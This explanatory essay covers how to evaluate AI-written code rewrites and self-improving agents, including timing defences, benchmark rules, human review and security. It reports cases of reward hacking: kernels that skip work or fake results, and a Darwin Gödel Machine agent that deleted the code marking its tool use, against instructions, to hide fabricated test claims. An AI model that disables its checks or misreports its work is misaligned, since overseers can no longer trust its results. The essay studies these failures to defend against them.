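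Checking a random sample of runs is often enough to catch a candidate that skips the work. If it skips the work in all 150 runs, checking any one of them reveals it. If it skips the work in only 15, checking ten random runs misses all of them about a third of the time, but skipping those 15 saves at most a tenth of the running time. The candidate must not be able to tell which runs the evaluator will check, and the evaluator must wait until the timer stops to compare the outputs.

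Some defences also restrict legitimate programs. SOL-ExecBench forbids kernels from using several queues because they could hide work there, so some submissions may be unable to use the methods behind the baseline they have to beat. Lin and colleagues accept this because large kernels for language models usually gain little from extra queues. For a program that depends on parallel work, the same ban could rule out the best rewrites.

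### Timing the whole system

The timer can also run outside the program being tested. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) puts each model-written kernel back into the software it came from, such as a system that serves language models. A separate program sends requests to that software and measures how long the responses take. The measured time includes all the work needed for the response, whichever part of the machine does it. The programs that measure time and accuracy run in processes the kernel can't reach.

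This also makes stored or fake results much harder to use. The rest of the model needs the kernel's output immediately and calls the kernel thousands of times with changing data. A wrong output will therefore probably make the model's answers worse, which a separate accuracy test can detect. Huang and colleagues argue from the design that this blocks the types of cheating Lin and colleagues found, but they don't report an experiment in which models tried to get past it.

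On 31 tasks, an average of 43% of five models' kernels passed all the unit tests, but measurements of the whole system showed that only 19% also preserved the accuracy of the model using them and kept response times roughly level with the human-written version. One kernel added partial sums in an order that varied from run to run and rounded them differently. Each error was tiny and the kernel passed every unit test, but the errors accumulated over many layers and thousands of steps until the model did worse on mathematics problems.

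An evaluator that measures only the whole system could easily miss small improvements. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, and RealisticTritonBench's response times vary by about 1% between runs. Such an evaluator also has to run an entire model for every candidate. A practical compromise is to time the kernel alone during the search and test the best candidates in the complete system before accepting one.

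### CANN Bench's four principles

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's benchmark for kernels on its Ascend chips, includes these defences in its rules. It sets out four principles: the measured program must be the submitted kernel; it must run on the target chip; its outputs must actually exist, and the evaluator must check them case by case; and the evaluator must keep control of the measurement.

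The first principle prevents a submission from passing the work to a library function that already does the same thing. On dedicated machines, Huawei can also configure the system so that such calls don't silently reach the installed version. An evaluator's rules against cheating depend on what the score is for. Blocking library calls makes sense in a test of whether a model can write a kernel, but for someone who only wants a faster program, calling a good library may be the best rewrite available. Pelleriti and colleagues found that adding a library was one of the edits most likely to raise a score.

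The second principle stops a kernel from moving the work to the ordinary processor, where the chip's timer might not record it. Gao and colleagues give no credit for speed unless the evaluator can observe the submitted kernel running on the chip, even if the output is correct. Because credit depends on this observation, the evaluator doesn't have to detect every possible trick. But a kernel that does run on the chip may lose its credit if the measuring tools fail to record it.

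For the third, the evaluator accepts only ordinary, fully computed outputs and tests each kernel on 20 public and 80 hidden cases. It can also repeat a case with new inputs to catch stored answers, but the standard ranking doesn't use this option. For the fourth, it rejects a run if the timing functions are no longer trustworthy.

Gao and colleagues describe the checks without revealing exactly what triggers them, which makes the checks harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to assess. The public leaderboard was still in preparation when the paper appeared, and the paper doesn't report how many submissions the checks rejected. Kernels that contain precompiled machine code, which is hard to read, still need manual review.

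### Scoring without running the submitted code

Anthropic's exercise allows a much stronger separation because the processor is simulated. The submitted Python code produces a list of instructions, which the simulated processor carries out to do the computation. The score is the number of cycles this takes.

Paradigm uses this to split scoring into two phases. In the first, the submitted code runs in an isolated environment and produces the instructions. The evaluator saves them as plain data and checks that they use only permitted parts of the processor. In the second, trusted code simulates the instructions and counts the cycles. The submitted Python doesn't run in this phase, so it cannot change the timer or the simulator.

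The evaluator repeats the test with nine new random inputs and uses the worst result, so a submission can't benefit from one lucky input. Paradigm still has a rule against exploiting the evaluator, since the simulator or the instruction check could contain a mistake. But a small simulator and a short list of permitted instructions are much easier to inspect than every program a model might write.

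The method works best when trusted code can interpret the output completely. It would also suit the circle-packing solver, whose output is a list of coordinates. For the log routine, the evaluator must measure running time, so it has to run the routine or settle for a simulator's estimate.

### Review by a second model

Automatic checks look for known kinds of interference. To find others, Lin and colleagues have a language model read every submission before it runs. The model can detect that a kernel stores its results under a misleading name, which a simple search for forbidden commands would miss. But it is little help against machine code hidden in a long string of characters, which some submissions contained.

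Lin and colleagues don't publish an error rate for this review, but it may be high. In KernelBench-Verified, a third of the kernels that both reviewing models flagged were false alarms.

Suppose that 580 of 4,000 submissions cheat, and that a reviewing model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would catch 522 cheating submissions and miss 58. It would also flag 171 honest ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. The 58 missed submissions are about 1.5% of the total, but they could be a much larger share of the winners, because cheating can produce very high scores and the search keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

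This is a good reason to have people examine the winners. Lin and colleagues require human review before any submission becomes a new baseline, and reviewing only those candidates is far less work than reading all 4,000 submissions. It would also suit a self-rewriting agent to have people review each version before it goes into use.

Li and colleagues have a second model review a rewrite only when the reward suddenly jumps. This saves computing time, but a new trick that gains only a few percent may never be reviewed. They give the reviewing model the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known tricks, which should help with variations on those tricks. Outside users on GitHub, not the reviewing model, found one of the tricks, in which a program postponed its computation until the correctness check.

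Capping the reward reduces the model's incentive to repeat a trick that gets past the evaluator. Li and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each reward lies from the average and cap the result at 1.5. If the average speedup is 1.2× and the standard deviation is 0.4, a false 18× speedup gets the same reward as a real 1.8× one. The cap also reduces the incentive to look for a real 5× speedup.

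They also remeasure very large speedups on a second graphics processor and accept them only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This catches temporary hardware disturbances but not a flaw in the timing method, which would give the same false result on both processors.

### When the agent can edit the check

A self-rewriting agent may be able to edit the evaluator or something the evaluator depends on. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case in an additional experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The underlying model sometimes invented tool use, writing that it had run the tests and that they had passed when it hadn't run anything. The researchers asked the system to rewrite its scaffold to fix this.

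The scaffold added special markers to its records whenever the agent used a tool. To detect invented tool use, the evaluator searched the model's own text for these markers, because finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three programming tasks and could score up to 2 points, with the second point depending on whether it actually used tools.

After only two modifications, one agent reached a perfect score. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the evaluator could no longer detect the invented tool use, which continued. Another agent made real progress but reached only 1.67 points, so ranking by score alone would have put the wrong agent first. A search that prefers high-scoring parents would also have been more likely to select the agent that had disabled the check.

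Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the check still relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. An evaluator has to protect its evidence as well as its code, for example by recording every tool call outside the scaffold and comparing that record with what the model wrote.

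If an evaluator judges an agent by the agent's own log, the routine that removes duplicate records affects what the evaluator sees. A faster version that also drops some records that aren't duplicates could make the agent look safer or more efficient. The evaluator would need its own log, which the agent can read but not change.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a system change much more of itself than the original Darwin Gödel Machine could. In the original, a fixed procedure analyzed the test results and wrote the instruction for the next improvement. Hyperagents combine the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program that can rewrite both. The improving part receives the agent's code, earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left.

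The system used this freedom to add a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, it gained about as much as the original system. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, tasks where Zhang and colleagues found that the original system struggled unless people adapted it. The changes that made it better at improving itself carried over to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

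In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the evaluation stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary test. The researchers say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify both. But if a system could modify its own evaluation, there would be no reason to trust its score. An agent that solves half its tasks could reach 100% by deleting the tasks it fails, and a rule that accepts higher scores would keep the change. In their discussion of safety, they suggest giving such a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it.

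### What has to stay fixed

An evaluator needs to test a candidate and the incumbent under the same conditions to choose between them. Those conditions have to stay the same in every round for the scores to show progress over a whole run. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and someone then removes 20 broken tasks that no agent can solve. The score rises from 50% to 62.5% although the agent hasn't changed. The removal may be a sensible correction, but the scores before and after it aren't comparable.

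The time and memory limits, the number of attempts and the underlying model are kept fixed, along with the tasks and answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent gained almost 10 points from a newer model alone, so the gain from changing the model halfway through a run could be mistaken for a large improvement in the scaffold.

The search procedure can change more freely than the evaluator. A new rule for choosing parents affects which candidates appear, but each candidate still has to pass the same test. However, the evaluator must count every candidate against its error budget.

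The agent may gradually adapt to a fixed test. Zhou and colleagues warn that this adaptation can look like general progress when related tasks are used to create changes, select them and report the final result. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen earlier version, under the same conditions, on tasks not used in the search. If both versions improve after a change to the machine or the model, the scaffold is probably not the cause.

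Evaluators sometimes need to change too. Li and colleagues had to correct their timer, and baselines become outdated as software improves. Gao and colleagues point out that the same kernel might score 2× against one version of the standard software but only 1.4× against the next. They store the baseline times with each task and plan to update them as new versions appear.

The proposer can suggest a change to the evaluator, but somebody else should approve it. The new evaluator should first judge programs already known to be good or bad, as Liu and colleagues did with the 14 prepared programs for Accelerate Bench. It then has to remeasure the incumbent before judging the next candidate. Stored versions also need new scores if the search can still use them as parents, because a version whose high score came from the old flaw would otherwise keep producing descendants.

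## What can a rewrite that passed every check still get wrong?

Even if the timings are exact, the tests catch every wrong result, and the rewrite can't interfere with the evaluator, the score only shows how one program performed on one benchmark. The rewrite may still barely speed up the system it belongs to, perform worse on real workloads, or damage something nobody measured. If the program is an agent, it may also be a poor starting point for the next rewrite.

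### A faster part of a slow program

The time saved by speeding up part of a program depends on how much of the total time that part takes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. Let p be the part's share of the original running time and s its speedup. If everything else takes as long as before,

new total time / old total time = (1 − p) + p/s.

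The share of time saved is therefore p × (1 − 1/s). AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, which gives p = 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3%.

VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* quotes the researcher Alexander Novikov as saying that the team improved the kernel's running time by 23%. If he meant that the kernel took 23% less time, its share of training time was 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%. Rounding in the reported 1% saving affects the estimate more than how the 23% is read. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% could put its share anywhere from 2.7% to 8%.

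Because the kernel accounted for 5.3% of training time, even reducing its runtime to zero would have made training only 1.06 times as fast. An engineer can calculate this limit before the search starts by using a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. If an agent's task takes ten minutes and the log routine accounts for 10 seconds of it, the routine's 2.5× speedup saves 6 seconds, or 1% of the total.

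The formula assumes that the parts run one after another and don't affect each other. In large training runs, chips often compute while they exchange data, so a faster kernel may only mean a longer wait for the data. Another change can also turn a small gain into a large one, as happened with postponed loading in Accelerate Bench. The best remedy is to time the whole system before accepting the rewrite.

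A rewrite that saves 1% can also take more resources to find than it saves. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called the gains at Google impressive but found too little published information to evaluate them in depth. He asked Google DeepMind to disclose the human time, the number of attempts and the computing resources behind AlphaEvolve's results. A 1% saving is probably worth far more than the search to a company that trains very large models, but it almost certainly doesn't justify the search for a small program that runs once a day.

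### A benchmark that differs from real use

Suppose most records in the test logs are duplicates, but a working agent's logs contain few. A new log routine could run faster on the benchmark by handling duplicates quickly and still be slower on real logs. The benchmark would correctly measure the routine's speed on the test logs, but not its speed in real use.

Zeng and colleagues looked for this problem in the largest gains reported for self-improving agents. They audited 12 benchmarks with three models, using instructions from two published methods and instructions they evolved themselves. An AI agent flagged instructions that might explain each gain. The researchers checked them by hand, wrote the most important one as a single rule, and added only that rule to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the single rule recovered a median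 of 90% of the gain.

The rule often exploited a peculiarity of the scoring. On eight benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluation and scored the same agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, five of the benchmarks gave these gains, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Peculiarity of the original evaluation | Full gain | Gain from one rule | Full gain after repair |
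|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Counted every formula as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Accepted only a bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option was correct whenever it appeared | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | Required almost exactly the expected wording | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions about texts) | Required exactly the expected wording | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

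On SpreadsheetBench, the agents learned to write finished numbers instead of formulas. This would annoy many users, because a fixed number doesn't update when someone corrects its inputs. The repair solved only part of the problem, because the grader still compares only values, even though the instructions for 151 of the 281 tasks ask for a formula. With two of the models, one method gained 11 to 13 points on those tasks and only 3 to 4 points on the other tasks.

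A benchmark can grade answers correctly and still not resemble real use. SearchQA is meant to test whether a model can answer questions from search results. When Zeng and colleagues graded answers by meaning and removed all the search results, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell only from 84.2% to 81.9%, and the other two models scored slightly higher without them. The models mostly knew the answers already, so a better score on SearchQA is weak evidence of an agent's ability to use search results.

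Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, the gain was still 5 to 8 points after the repair because of better document retrieval. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite scaffolds gained 16 to 32 points with the two stronger models, mainly because the original scaffold kept only the last two steps of the agent's history. In one run, changing that setting alone gained 29 points. A large gain from a single change is a reason to inspect the change, but the change may be good.

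The audit shows that one rule was enough to reproduce most gains, but the evolved instructions may also contain other useful advice. The audit covers only instructions and scaffolds, but the false speedups in KernelBench suggest that programs scored by running time can have the same problem.

Testing the simplest part of a rewrite by itself, as the audit did, takes little computing. It also helps to run a short search first and compare its score with results on separate, realistic data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a Google team did this when using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The team investigated why the separate results lagged behind the score before running a larger search.

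### Security

An evaluator that scores only speed gives the proposer no reason to preserve anything else. Security is especially at risk because safety checks take time to run and ordinary inputs rarely fail them.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed a security review. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. They found 387 vulnerabilities in the 400 resulting versions. Requests for efficiency produced 124 of them, including 37 of the 87 critical ones, more than any other kind of request. In one program, the first revision removed the checks that kept it within its own memory, and the seventh added code that could use memory after releasing it.

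Ten programs is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models still make such mistakes. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that leading models wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time, even when the prompt asked for secure code and the result passed its unit tests.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an acceptance rule helps prevent revisions from adding vulnerabilities. They again had models revise each program for ten rounds, this time using 24 small security-related programs in Python and Java. With GPT-4o and no acceptance rule, about 38% of the programs revised for performance ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to an automatic code scanner. They then used GPT-5-Nano to compare several rules across requests for speed, new features, security and general improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 read the first and last versions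 to look for weaknesses the scanner had missed.

| A revision had to… | More serious vulnerabilities, according to the scanner | More hidden weaknesses, according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| meet no condition | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| pass the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| add no vulnerability that the scanner finds | 0% | 20.8% |
| pass both the tests and the scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| pass both, stay within a size limit and keep all protected code | 0% | 2.1% |

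It would be surprising if tests made code less secure. If each rule covered 96 sequences of revisions, as in the rest of the study, 22.9% and 12.5% are 22 and 12 sequences, and the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that tests and scanners don't protect security is much stronger. For example, when asked for better performance, the model replaced the handling of specific errors with a block that silently ignored them. The program still worked on ordinary inputs, and the scanner had no rule against the change.

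The last rule in the table worked best because it protected particular code. The system lists the functions that validate inputs or check permissions, then rejects revisions that remove them. But only 77% of the requested changes got through, compared with all of them without a rule. A similar list would suit an evaluator that accepts rewrites for speed, since there is seldom a good reason to drop a permission check to make code faster.

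### Readability, energy and rare loads

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, had three models fix problems in real Python projects and then revise the fixes to improve one quality at a time. Ten of GPT-4o's patches still worked after it revised them for speed. A code scanner found more maintainability problems than before in four of these patches (17 instead of 3 in one case), fewer in one, and the same number in five.

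The total number of problems can mislead, since a single patch accounted for 386 of the 425 problems in the first versions of GPT-4o's 17 patches. The human patches for the same issues had 30 in total. Peak memory use rose in all ten patches that GPT-4o revised for speed, to between 168 and 223 MB. These figures are so similar across unrelated patches that the measuring setup may have caused part of the increase.

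Two other papers also report less readable code. *SysLLMatic* (2025) reports that faster versions of whole programs often had more complicated control flow, although this varied between applications. In *SWE-CI* (2026), code written by language models followed formatting rules better than human code but scored worse on a measure of maintainability.

Readability may matter less if models do most of the maintenance. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) suggests that agents could use techniques that people avoid because they make code hard to read, such as writing out the repeated steps of a loop. But *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), which tested follow-up changes to code written by agents and by people, found that agents' code creates a maintenance burden that grows as others reuse and extend it. Standard code metrics mostly failed to explain the difference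 in maintainability, so the most reliable check may be to have a person or another agent make a typical change to the rewritten code and see whether the change works.

Energy use is much easier to measure, but speed is an imperfect guide to it. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) compares two kernels that both ran 2.52 times as fast as the baseline. One used 1,802 millijoules, 11.6% less than the other's 2,038. The system that produced the more efficient kernel compares candidates' energy use only when they are equally fast, so an evaluator can adopt the same rule without giving up any speed.

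Writing the faster code takes energy too. Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026), in *Green Code or Costly Code?*, had 11 open models optimise solutions to 1,000 programming problems, with four settings for each model. In 42 of the 44 combinations, the optimised code used more energy per problem than highly rated human solutions, by between 4% and 886%. The other two combinations used less, but the code would have to run about 3.4 million and 64 million times to save as much energy as the models had spent on it. The general formula is

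break-even runs = energy spent on the rewrite / energy saved per run.

These models were fairly small, and top-rated human solutions are hard to beat. The result can be very different when the existing code is inefficient. Emami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rewrite cut the energy per run from 318 to 2.6 joules, and within 100 runs had saved more energy than was used to generate it. An evaluator should therefore use the existing code's energy consumption in the formula, and a realistic estimate of how often the program will run.

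Behaviour under rare loads is the hardest of these properties to test, because testers have to think of the load first. If a rewrite stalls once in 100,000 runs, a benchmark with 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the stall, but a service that runs the program a million times a day will stall about ten times. Tests with very large inputs, little free memory or many simultaneous users will find some of these problems before release, and engineers have to monitor the running service to find the rest.

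### Scoring an agent by its descendants

A self-rewriting agent's current performance may be a poor guide to how good its later versions will be. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between the two in earlier systems. An agent can score well because of a trick that is hard to build on, while a lower-scoring agent may have a cleaner design or better tools for editing its own code.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate of its potential is

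tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A solves 25 of 50 tasks, and its two descendants solve 24 and 23. Agent B solves only 20, but its descendants solve 27 and 31. A search guided by individual scores would choose A over B, since A scored 50% and B scored 40%. The clade scores, which pool each agent's results with those of its descendants, are 72/150 = 48% for A and 78/150 = 52% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to rewrite B next.

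To choose which agent to rewrite, the system draws a random value for each one from a range that narrows as its results accumulate, then picks the agent with the highest value. Agents with few results can therefore still be chosen. The system also tests agents on one task at a time and decides after each test whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent a batch of tasks at once, even if it fails the first nine.

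The search ran 8,000 such tests on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks and the best agent solved 61.4%, more than any human-designed agent on the leaderboard achieved with that model. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the share solved rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a smaller gain but still evidence that the agent improved in general. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model.

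The case for the clade score itself is weaker. On 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. It used less than half the processor time, but much of that saving probably came from running rewrites and tests in parallel. The clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on these tasks when agents with more test results were given more weight. When all agents counted equally, the correlation was 0.51, only slightly above the 0.41 and 0.44 of the older measures. On Polyglot, however, the unweighted correlation was 0.87, far above those of the older measures.

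Wang and colleagues' definition of later success may also exaggerate the link. They use the best score among an agent's descendants, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be high even if the agents are ordinary. The more often the search chooses an agent, the more descendants it has, and so the more chances of a lucky score. They left out the most directly related results when calculating the correlations, but this doesn't remove the advantage of having many descendants.

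A system that knew the true potential of each clade (an agent and all its descendants) could provably make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, assuming that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable and searching for proofs takes no time. A real search can only estimate that potential, and a new agent has no descendants to base the estimate on. The practical remedy is to keep promising older versions, let several of them produce successors, and choose the version to use by its own results on new tasks.

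### Review, staged release and monitoring

Human reviewers can notice a missing permission check or an unreadable function even if no benchmark measures it. Shukla and colleagues recommend a review after every round, before problems accumulate. In their experiment, programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

Reviewing 3,000 rewrites at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for nine people, and 15 minutes is very little time to find a subtle security problem. Reviewing a random 5% would take only 38 hours, but it would mainly give an estimate of how common faults are. If reviewers found no faults in those 150 rewrites, up to about 2% of all the rewrites (60 of 3,000) could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. It makes more sense to review every rewrite that touches security, stored data or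 the evaluator, and a random sample of the others.

A staged release, like the one in the claude.ai sprint, limits the damage from problems that no benchmark covers, but rare problems take many requests to detect. Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of requests and the new one in 0.2%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 18,500 requests to *each* version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large website handles that many within minutes, but an internal tool might need months.

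The stages also take time. Releasing 3,000 rewrites one per day would take more than eight years, so developers have to release many together. If a group of 50 causes a problem, they can switch off half of it, see whether the problem remains, and repeat until they find the cause, usually in about six steps. This fails when two changes cause a problem only when both are on. Ten on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and Anthropic's engineers added nearly 200 switches during the claude.ai sprint.

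Monitoring after release can show whether a gain lasts. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was still saving computing resources after more than a year in use. But a gain is hard to attribute to one rewrite when hundreds of other changes arrive in the same week. A company can keep a small share of its machines on the old version for comparison, but those machines then don't benefit from the improvement. Monitoring can also raise false alarms. If each of 3,000 harmless rewrites has a 1% chance of triggering one, engineers will investigate about 30 problems that don't exist.

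Switching back to the old version can't undo some kinds of damage. If the new log routine deletes records that only look like duplicates, restoring the old routine won't bring them back. The safest approach is to keep the original logs until the new routine has been shown to work reliably in use. At 2 GB a day, keeping them for 90 days would take 180 GB of storage, which is worth using to be able to recover deleted records.
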